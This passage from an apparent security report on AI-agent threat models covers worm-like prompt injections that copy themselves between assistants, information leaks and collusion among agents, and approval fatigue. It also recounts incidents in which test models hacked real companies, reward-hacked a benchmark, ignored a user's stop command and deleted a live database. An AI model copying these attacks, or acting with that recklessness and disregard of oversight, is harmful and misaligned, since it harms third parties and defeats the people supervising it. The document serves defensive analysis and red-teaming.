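Chains did much better in a study of leaks. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran MAMA, the test mentioned earlier in which one agent tries to extract made-up personal details from another. The attacking agent presented its questions as part of a shared task. The researchers tested six arrangements of agents for up to ten rounds, with messages passing both ways along each link.

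With six agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, the attacker recovered 25.3% of the details in a complete network, 23.2% in a star, 15.1% in a tree and 13.0% in a chain. Distance explains much of this. With the target at one end of the chain, the leak shrank steadily as the attacker moved away:

| Links between target and attacker | Details recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% |
| 2 | 13.5% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
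| 4 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 1.3% |

A chain of agents makes it harder to extract a secret from a distance, but also harder to correct a false statement. In MAMA, a secret reaches the attacker only if every agent between the target and the attacker passes it on. Two agents in a six-agent chain are on average 2.3 links apart, compared with one link in a complete network. In He and colleagues' chain, the attacker was in the middle. The last agent received only what the victim passed on and never saw the first agent's original message, so it had little basis for an objection.

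A chain gives little protection between neighbours, though. Leakage between adjacent agents was 21.8%, close to the 22% to 28% for pairs in the complete network. The ranking is also less reliable for models that leak little. With four agents running on GPT-4o, the chain leaked 3.2% and the star 2.5%, which is too small a difference to base a design on.

The invoice company should therefore keep the dispute agent several steps away from other suppliers' prices, but not make it the only source of information about a disputed invoice. The invoice agent should be able to read the original hold as well as the dispute agent's account of it.

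### Instructions that copy themselves

A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself to other computers. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built one out of text and named it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. The worm travels in an email that contains a jailbreak, an instruction to copy the whole text into the reply, and a harmful task. An email assistant stores the message and later retrieves it as background while drafting another email. The draft then carries a copy to the next person's assistant, which also stores it.

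The researchers built their own assistant and gave it 100 real emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose email is public. The worm's harmful task was to add private information from other emails to the draft. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails as background, the worm was retrieved, copied itself and leaked information in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts. The worm's opening text affected retrieval, and a paragraph about Enron worked much better than a general greeting.

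In a separate test, Cohen and colleagues passed the worm through 20 assistants in a row, assuming that each one retrieved it. At the twentieth assistant, copying and leaking still worked nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. These laboratory tests show that such a worm can work, but not that one has spread through real email. Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that compares an assistant's input with its output to find copied text. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless emails.

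Zhang and colleagues tested a worm on OpenClaw agents. The worm gets an agent to copy it into a configuration file that the agent loads at the start of every session. The file then contains instructions to run the attacker's task and send the worm to other agents in the agent's group chats. In 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, the worm installed itself, ran its task and spread. Some agents blocked the harmful task but still passed the worm on, so a test that checked only for the task would have missed the spread.

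Agents can also infect each other without exchanging messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated assistants with private memories, working for different people who share ordinary files. One assistant reads a poisoned report and saves the instructions in it, then writes them into a later document that somebody else's assistant reads. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one poisoned file infected at least one assistant in 80% of runs, and the infection passed through at least four assistants in 24%. The main tests depended on an outside service run by the attacker, which put a clean copy of the instructions into each new document. A company could block that service by allowing its assistants to contact only approved addresses.

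This kind of attack may arise without a human inventing it. According to the same paper, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages had emerged during adversarial training of its models. OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tools.

### Estimating the spread

If each compromised agent sends messages to *k* others, and each message succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of new infections per compromised agent is:

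R = *k* × *p*

Suppose the company's suppliers also use agents to handle disputes, and each infected agent contacts eight others, with a 20% chance of infecting each one. Each infected agent then infects an average of 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 others (R = 1.6), so one infection leads to an average of about four new ones in the third round (1.6³ = 4.1). If a limit on messages cuts contacts to four, R falls to 0.8, and the outbreak dies out after an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 infections, including the first.

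Zhang and colleagues assume five contacts per agent. This gives R = 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for Minimax M2.5, the most vulnerable model they tested, and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi K2.5, the most resistant. Both success rates allow the worm up to three attempts on each agent. Kimi's rate on the first attempt was only 22%, which would reduce R to 1.1, so limiting repeated attempts could matter almost as much as using a more resistant model.

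The formula assumes that every agent has the same number of fresh contacts and that *p* stays constant, but neither holds for long. When agents reworded the OpenClaw worm as they passed it on, its instructions became vaguer and less authoritative with each copy. Versions that passed on a web address or a plugin kept the text intact and spread further.

The shared-file study also ran larger simulations with 30 assistants. Early in an outbreak, each infected assistant infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, but this number fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. The average was misleading because 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the infections. The total grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially, because assistants could only catch the infection when their users gave them an infected file.

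The formula can also underestimate how long an outbreak lasts. One infected document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end such an outbreak, because the next infected file can restore the instructions.

Zhang and colleagues' projection for 40,000 OpenClaw agents should therefore be treated with caution. It predicts that 37% to 58% would remain infected even if people cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle. But it assumes that each agent keeps meeting five others, with no clusters or isolated groups.

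### False agreement

Requiring three agents to agree before the invoice company pays gives less protection if the agents share a weakness. Suppose each agent wrongly accepts 5% of false invoices. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same false invoice only 0.05³ = 0.0125% of the time. But if 2% of false invoices contain something that fools all three, the combined rate is at least 2%, or 160 times as high. Adding a fourth agent with the same weakness would hardly lower that rate.

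Agents often share weaknesses because they run on the same model, read the same poisoned note or see each other's answers before giving their own. An attacker can exploit this by fooling one agent and letting it persuade the others. An attacker who controls two agents can also make them collude, with each confirming the other's false statement. For example, if the attacker controls both the invoice agent and the bank-details agent, their agreement is not evidence that either is correct.

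The complete network in He et al. provides some indirect evidence. Its agents all ran on GPT-4o and discussed each question before a separate model gave the final answer, yet interfering with one agent often changed the result. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of using one model from the effect of persuasion. A tester could do so by giving the checking agent a different model in one test and hiding the other agents' answers from it in another.

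### What signatures and authority checks can stop

Microsoft recommends giving each agent a verifiable identity when the company sets it up, and attaching proof of that identity to every message. Orchestrators should also reject any role that an agent merely claims to have. These measures help much more against some attacks than others:

| Attack | Signed messages | Authority check on each request |
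|---|---|---|
| False identity | Expose an impostor who lacks the agent's key | Limits what a stolen identity can do |
| Inflated permissions | Don't help if the agent making the claim is genuine | Rejects requests outside the agent's real permissions |
| Altered messages | Expose changes made after signing | Limits the damage from a change that gets through |
| Self-copying instructions | Don't help, because an infected agent signs its own messages | Limits the harm but may not stop the spread |
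| False agreement | Show that different agents answered, but not that they judged independently | Helps only if one approval must come from an independent source |

A signature proves who sent a message but not that its contents are safe. In the invoice example, the dispute agent is genuine and nobody has altered its message, so a signature would make the supplier's false claim look more trustworthy.

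A better defence is to make the release depend on proof of the manager's decision. When the manager settles a dispute, ordinary software could create a single-use token for that invoice and amount, much like Hardy's capability. The dispute agent can pass the token on but can't create one. The hold-control software rejects any request without a valid token, even if the complaint has fooled both agents.

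A worm needs different limits, because an agent may have permission to pass on messages. OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, stopped Zhang and colleagues' worm completely. None of the public configurations they examined enabled the controls needed to break the cycle of infection.

### Testing a group of agents

Testers have less published work on multi-agent attacks than on attacks against single agents. Only 4 of the 98 sources that Truong-Le and colleagues kept came from their search for multi-agent attacks. A red team can't test a group of agents by attacking each one alone, because the systems Triedman and colleagues tested ran code that individual agents had refused to produce.

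The team should begin by taking control of one agent in an isolated copy of the system. For the invoice company, the dispute agent is the obvious first choice because outsiders can write to it. The team can make it send false status reports, claim the manager's authority and contradict the other agents, then record which messages lead to an action. The team should repeat the test with each other agent, because He and colleagues' results show how much an agent's position can matter.

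Testers can measure spread safely by using a harmless marker in place of a real worm. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) used a random codeword unrelated to the task and followed it through groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. A codeword shows where information travels, but agents may repeat it more readily than a hostile instruction, so testers also need controlled injections. They should record separately whether each agent receives, saves, passes on and acts on the text.

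The results should report how many agents each infected agent goes on to infect, because an average can hide one agent whose output all the others read. The length of the test also matters, because an infection may still be spreading when the test ends. In the shared-file study, this was possible in 65 of 69 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and counting those infections as finished would have made the attack look weaker than it was. The team should also clear the agents' memories partway through the test and check whether shared files reinfect them.

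Finally, the team should change how the agents are arranged and repeat the attacks. It could let the bank-details agent read the original invoice instead of the invoice agent's summary, or remove the direct link between the dispute agent and the invoice agent. It should test each version for both false statements and leaks, because a change that reduces one may increase the other.

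## Degree of autonomy and reversibility of actions, 2023 to 2026

The invoice company now stops asking an employee to approve each payment. The agent keeps the same model, tools and credentials, but a mistaken payment that an employee might have caught leaves the company's account before anyone sees it.

Only the agent's degree of autonomy, meaning how much it does before a person must decide or approve, has changed. Its capability (what its model can do well) and its permissions (the actions its credentials allow) are the same. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set autonomy separately from capability and permissions. For example, a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised all day.

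### Five roles for the user

Engineers have graded automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. It adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who define each level by the role left to the user. Applied to invoices, they look like this:

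| Level and user's role | How the work gets done | Chance to catch an error that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The employee directs the work, and the agent helps when asked | None |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work in parallel, and the employee can edit the agent's work or take over | The employee no longer sees every step |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the employee for advice | The employee can request corrections but may be unable to make them directly |
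| 4. Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action | The employee no longer discusses the plan, so a wrong assumption can survive until the final request |
| 5. Observer | The agent decides everything, and the employee can only read the log or shut it down | Nobody reviews a payment before it leaves |

Suppose the agent confuses two suppliers with similar names. An employee acting as a collaborator might notice while working on the same batch, and one acting as a consultant might notice if the agent asks which supplier they meant. An approver sees only a payment of a normal amount to a genuine supplier. If the employee is an observer, the company will probably learn of the mistake when the unpaid supplier complains.

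Attackers also gain from this autonomy. In the earlier example of the inflated invoice, the supplier still needed an employee to approve the payment after the agents had lifted the hold. When agents can pay without that approval, the supplier only has to fool the agents. An attacker can also time the attack. An email that arrives on Friday evening may give the agent a whole weekend to make payments before anyone reads the log.

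A higher autonomy level doesn't always mean more risk than the level below it. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only one simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several autonomy scales, lists over-reliance as a danger even at level 1.

### How much autonomy people grant

The best data come from Anthropic, which can observe how people use Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

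Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The median turn lasts around 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from about 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits mattered as well as the models' abilities.

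Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. These figures need some caution because Claude classified the calls and often overestimated human involvement. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes tend to be easier to reverse than in finance.

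These results suggest that users as well as developers decide how autonomous an agent is. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, but many users turned this off. The invoice company's threat model should therefore record the level of autonomy at which employees run the agent, which may be higher than the agent's designers intended.

### How approval fails

Human approval protects the company only if the employee reads the request, understands what the action will do and is prepared to refuse. Too many requests make each of these less likely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless.

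The second article describes an experiment that gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but the decline is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

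In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and fewer than half said they read permission requests carefully.

Unclear descriptions cause a different kind of failure. A request may show a command or a file name without explaining the consequence, and one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees approved an action expecting one thing, but the agent did another. Better wording helps people understand a request but doesn't guarantee a good decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry spent a simulated day with an assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant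 described every action in plain language.

People who had to decide on every action still approved 40% of the seven unrequested actions. Some of these approvals were harmless, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people in this group did. Excluding that call, the group approved 32%. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Yan's groups didn't differ reliably in how much control they felt they had, so asking users whether they feel in control is a poor test of an approval system.

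An agent's requests can each look harmless but cause harm together. For example, an agent might ask to merge two supplier records that look like duplicates, then to archive one set of bank details, then to pay the open invoices. An employee could reasonably approve each request, yet together they might send one supplier's money to another. Asking people to approve the whole plan may help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but 3% of individual requests, although they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

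Approval systems can also send users fewer requests, about more important actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that interrupt the user only when an action would reach outside an isolated workspace, and others that let the user edit an action before approving it. In the scientific computing service described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), agents edit files in the user's project without asking. They need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, because a small change to a settings file could alter their own permissions. They also need approval to submit a computing job, even if the user has turned off routine requests.

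Such systems are still unusual. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tended either to make frequent requests or to use automatic review that users could barely inspect or control.

### Least agency

OWASP's list of agent risks came with a principle called "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes as giving agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Unlike least privilege, which limits what an agent's credentials allow, least agency limits how much the agent does with them before a person is involved. The name is slightly confusing because Feng and colleagues use "agency" for an agent's capacity to act, which depends on its tools, and keep it separate from autonomy.

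For the invoice company, least agency means setting the agent's autonomy separately for each kind of action. The agent could read invoices, prepare payments, and submit small payments to registered suppliers without approval. It would need approval for large payments and for any first payment to a changed account. If 30 of the company's 1,000 monthly payments need approval, an employee can give each one proper attention.

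Deciding which actions matter is difficult. If the agent's own model decides, an injection that manipulates a payment may also lead the model to classify the payment as routine. Fixed rules, such as a limit on the amount, avoid this problem but can't cover every case. Yan also tested a model that sorted tools by consequence. In a simulation where users had banned a type of action, such as deleting, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that could perform that action. Yan concludes that such sorting isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

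### Four questions about reversibility

An agent's mistake matters less if the company can undo it. Whether an action is reversible depends on four questions: can anyone undo it, who can, how quickly, and what has leaked or what have people relied on in the meantime? Typical answers differ a lot:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Who? | How quickly? | What may have happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
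| Deleting a file that has a backup | Yes, except for changes since the last backup | The company | Minutes or hours | Someone may have worked from incomplete records |
| Making a payment | Sometimes | The bank, or a recipient who agrees to return the money | Hours to weeks | A thief may have moved the money, or a supplier may have shipped goods |
| Sending an email | Only briefly, if the email service allows it | The sender | Usually seconds | The recipient may have read it, forwarded it or acted on it |
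| Disclosing private data | No, though the company can replace a leaked password | Nobody | Never | Anyone who received the data may have copied it |

The same action can be reversible in one system and irreversible in another. If an agent deletes a supplier's record, the company can restore it from last night's backup, but the loss may be permanent if the agent's credential also lets it delete the backup.

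### Undo, staged commits and damage confinement

In *GoEX*, which describes a program for carrying out an agent's actions, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose letting the agent act first and having a person check afterwards. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code that will carry it out. Acting first is acceptable only if the person can undo the action or the possible damage is small.

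The simplest way to make an agent's actions reversible is to pair each one with an undo action. A developer can supply the pairs, or a model can write the undo action when the agent acts. GoEX records whether a reversal worked so that it can use the result next time. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once, but even one mistake may be unacceptable for a large payment. For databases and files, GoEX can first test a model-written reversal on a copy in an isolated environment.

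A staged commit is more dependable because the database guarantees the rollback, so the user doesn't have to rely on a model-generated method for reversing a change. The database holds the agent's changes as provisional until the user either commits them, which makes them permanent, or rolls them back. This slows work, partly because other users may have to wait. GoEX can also treat several actions as one unit, so that if any of them fails, the system returns to where it started. For files, it uses Git, a program that keeps earlier versions but can restore only files inside the folder it tracks.

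Damage confinement is for actions that nobody can undo. Patil and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may read emails but not send them. GoEX also gives the agent credentials only for services named in the user's request, so a request to send a chat message doesn't give it access to the user's bank. It finds the names with a simple text search, which is easy to check but fails when the request doesn't name the service.

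Patil and colleagues present a design and a working program but don't measure how often the undo actions succeed. They accept that checking afterwards doesn't suit everything, and suggest that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

Later products use reversibility to decide when an action needs a check. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. It doesn't review edits inside the project folder, because users can inspect them through version control. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the second model is also shown which changes are uncommitted. The invoice company can make payments similarly reversible by having the agent prepare them during the day and sending them to the bank the next afternoon, so that an employee can cancel any of them before then.

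### Two deletions

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The agent wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data. Replit then began separating its agents' development databases from the live ones.

The deletion was reversible, but a user who trusted the agent's answer might not have tried to restore the data. A company therefore needs to run its own restore tests to know what it can recover. Separating the databases also protects the live data better than a freeze that exists only as an instruction, because an agent can't delete data it has no access to.

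Yan describes a more recent case, in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking and didn't stop when she told it to. Her request for confirmation, like a rule against following instructions in emails, was just text for the model to weigh. The case also shows that supervision by interruption works only if the stop command takes effect before the damage is done. The invoice company's off-switch should cut the agent's access to the bank directly, without relying on the model to obey.

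### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published joint advice on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates each with a scenario:

| Category | What goes wrong | Scenario |
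|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone uses its identity | An attacker takes over a procurement agent's access |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up insecurely | A support agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up, and an attacker moves from it to the agents for billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or someone manipulates it | An insider asks an agent to install updates and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
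| Structural | Connections between agents and tools spread a failure | Agents keep handing tasks to one another until the system is overloaded, then accept false outputs and a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an outcome | Several agents handle a payment, and scattered logs hide which one made the mistake |

The procurement scenario closely resembles the invoice company's. An organisation lets an agent manage purchase approvals and vendor messages, with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent, and other agents gradually come to trust the agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses and inherits the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering alerts, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried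 out every action. The guidance calls this a confused deputy.

It started with an ordinary mistake. The organisation granted broad access to avoid delays and never reviewed it, even though the agent's role had grown. The invoice company could easily make the same mistake as it adds features to its agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to extend their autonomy gradually as evidence accumulates. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They should classify actions by likely impact, probability and reversibility. A person should approve high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records, and the system should hold any request to delete logs until someone reviews it. The agent should stop and ask in uncertain situations.

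The guidance advises organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" over efficiency gains until security practices and standards mature. A strict reading would bar the invoice company's agent from making payments without approval, because payments are not low-risk. The advice to extend autonomy gradually may allow small payments to registered suppliers. Either way, the guidance relies heavily on human approval, which the evidence from Anthropic's testers suggests works poorly unless requests are rare.

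### The case for wider autonomy

Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would slow agents down without necessarily making them safer. It thinks the important thing is whether a person can monitor the agent and intervene. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users.

Its main evidence is the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers caught 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had missed. Requiring the testers' approval as well would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

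Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Auto mode also blocked all 720 prompt injection attempts in an outside test, but only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, which leaves little for auto mode to improve. Customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, though this may partly reflect which customers chose it.

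Auto mode would compare less well with a careful reviewer than with a tired one. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In the cases it missed, auto mode usually identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review for high-stakes systems, and still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

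Anthropic and the Five Eyes guidance both call for people to review the most consequential actions, so they differ mainly over how much an agent may do without such a review. Anthropic's case is fairly strong for routine coding, because programmers can test code and restore earlier versions, but it doesn't transfer easily to payments. Anthropic itself notes that checking an agent's work in finance may take significant effort, and an employee who finds a theft in the log can't recover the money by reversing the agent's action.

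### Expected loss and what to test first

Reversibility can change which actions a red team should test first. An expected-loss calculation shows how:

expected monthly loss = *n* × *p* × [(1 − *r*) × *L* + *c*]

Here *n* is the number of actions a month and *p* the chance that any one of them is wrong. *L* is the loss if nobody reverses the action, *r* the share of that loss the company can recover, and *c* the cost of trying. The following numbers are invented for illustration:

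| | Deleting duplicate invoices | Paying into a newly changed account |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a month (*n*) | 1,000 | 50 |
| Chance of a mistake (*p*) | 2% | 0.2% |
| Loss if nobody reverses it (*L*) | $500 | $40,000 |
| **Expected loss, ignoring reversal** | **$10,000** | **$4,000** |
| Share recovered (*r*) | 95% | 10% |
| Cost of trying to reverse it (*c*) | $10 | $200 |
| **Expected loss, allowing for reversal** | **$700** | **$3,620** |

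The red team should start with the agent's payments rather than its deletions, because wrong payments are the bigger problem once reversals are counted. The agent deletes about 20 genuine invoices a month by mistake, but the company restores nearly all of them before a supplier charges a late fee. The agent sends only one wrong payment every ten months on average, but the company recovers little of the money.

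That ranking depends on the backup. If the agent can also delete the backup, the expected loss from deletions returns to about $10,000. Before giving deletions a low priority, the team should restore some deleted invoices and check that the agent's credentials can't reach the backup.

Holding new payments for a day would help in a similar way. If employees caught enough mistakes during that day to raise the share recovered to 80%, the expected loss from payments would fall to $820. The team would need to test whether employees check the held payments and whether the agent can release them early.

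An attacker would change the calculation again, because *p* would no longer reflect only honest mistakes. A thief has much more reason to target payments than duplicate invoices. If attacks raised the chance of a wrong payment from 0.2% to 1%, the expected loss without the delay would be $18,100 a month.

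## The agent itself as a source of threat, 2025 to 2026

The invoice agent can now pay suppliers without approval, consult other agents and remember what it has read. So far the threat model has mostly covered people who might use these abilities against the company, but it also needs to cover what the agent might do when nobody has attacked it.

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked industry and researchers about threats from agents themselves. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists attacks through harmful data, deliberately planted backdoors, and the risk that "uncompromised models" may threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by exploiting a loophole in their instructions. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs,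 Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that ordinary security principles still apply but need adapting to agents.

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

### Harm with and without an attacker

An agent can do harm because of an attacker's goal, because of a badly specified goal, or because it pursues a reasonable goal recklessly:

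| Source of the harm | In the invoice company | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's goal | A thief's email makes the agent pay a false account | How much a stranger's text can influence payments |
| A badly specified goal | The manager asks for no overdue invoices by Friday, and the agent changes the due dates | The goal, or how the company measures it |
| Reckless pursuit of a task | The manager asks the agent to pay a supplier. The bank rejects the agent's key, so the agent uses an employee's password that it found in a shared file | The model's training, and what the agent can reach |

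Training the model to resist injections would not prevent the changed due dates or the use of the password, because no injection caused them. System-theoretic analysis can cover all three cases. The Five Eyes guidance lists harmful pursuit of a goal among its behaviour risks.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information, the flag, from a target machine. In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The instructions didn't specify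 which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking because the tests were meant to measure their full ability.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public store of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept describing everything as a simulation |
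| An internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, searched for it elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system | Decided that the internet was a replica, but stopped when it recognised the company |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
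| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | Briefly wondered whether the machine was unrelated, but never whether it had permission |

Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the testing software prevented it. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

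In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend). Anthropic revised this judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which also disclosed the Opus 4.6 case. It now finds that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

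Meta and Google had similar cases. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited software flaws to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published accounts, which give this sequence for 2026:

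| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | During training, an agent that can't obtain a file leaves a note asking for it in a shared store of software packages. Other agents find such notes and add their own |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the store. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but the staff on call advise that the test needn't stop |
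| July 5–7 | OpenAI finds that someone has gained administrator control of the store, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19–21 | Another alert leads OpenAI to its agents' role. It informs Hugging Face and then the public |

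The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

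The test contributed to the attack. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their notes. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. This is reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as its designers intended. Training had sometimes encouraged it. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it and received the reward.

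*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a different motive for the attack on Hugging Face. It reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score anyway. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents.

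Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, and they inferred these motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. The difference still matters to a tester. Hiding the solutions would remove most of the incentive if the agents were looking for solutions, but the scorer also needs protection if they were trying to fool it.

### The agent as an actor in the threat model

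The invoice company can add its own agent to the threat model, and describe it far more accurately than it can describe a thief:

| | A thief | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The company's money | Finishing the assigned task |
| Access at the start | The address of the accounts mailbox | The mailbox, the supplier records, the payment tool and two other agents |
| Knowledge | A copied invoice and some guesses | Its instructions, its notes and the descriptions of its tools |
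| What might stop it | Cost, and the fear of prison | Its training, its permissions and the off-switch |

In an attack tree, each step takes the attacker effort or resources. An agent starts near the goal at the top of the tree because the company has already given it most of the access it would need. It also doesn't need a motive to steal, since an obstacle in an ordinary task may be enough to lead it to misuse that access.

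OpenAI also warns against assessing weaknesses one at a time, because agents can share discoveries and combine them. The invoice company's three agents have different permissions, but they might all read the same payments guide. An agent that found a password could leave it in the guide for one with more access.

### Containing the test

A test environment looks low-risk if everything inside it is fictional. But a red team often removes safeguards to see what an agent can do, which makes the environment part of the attack surface. The incidents suggest several precautions:

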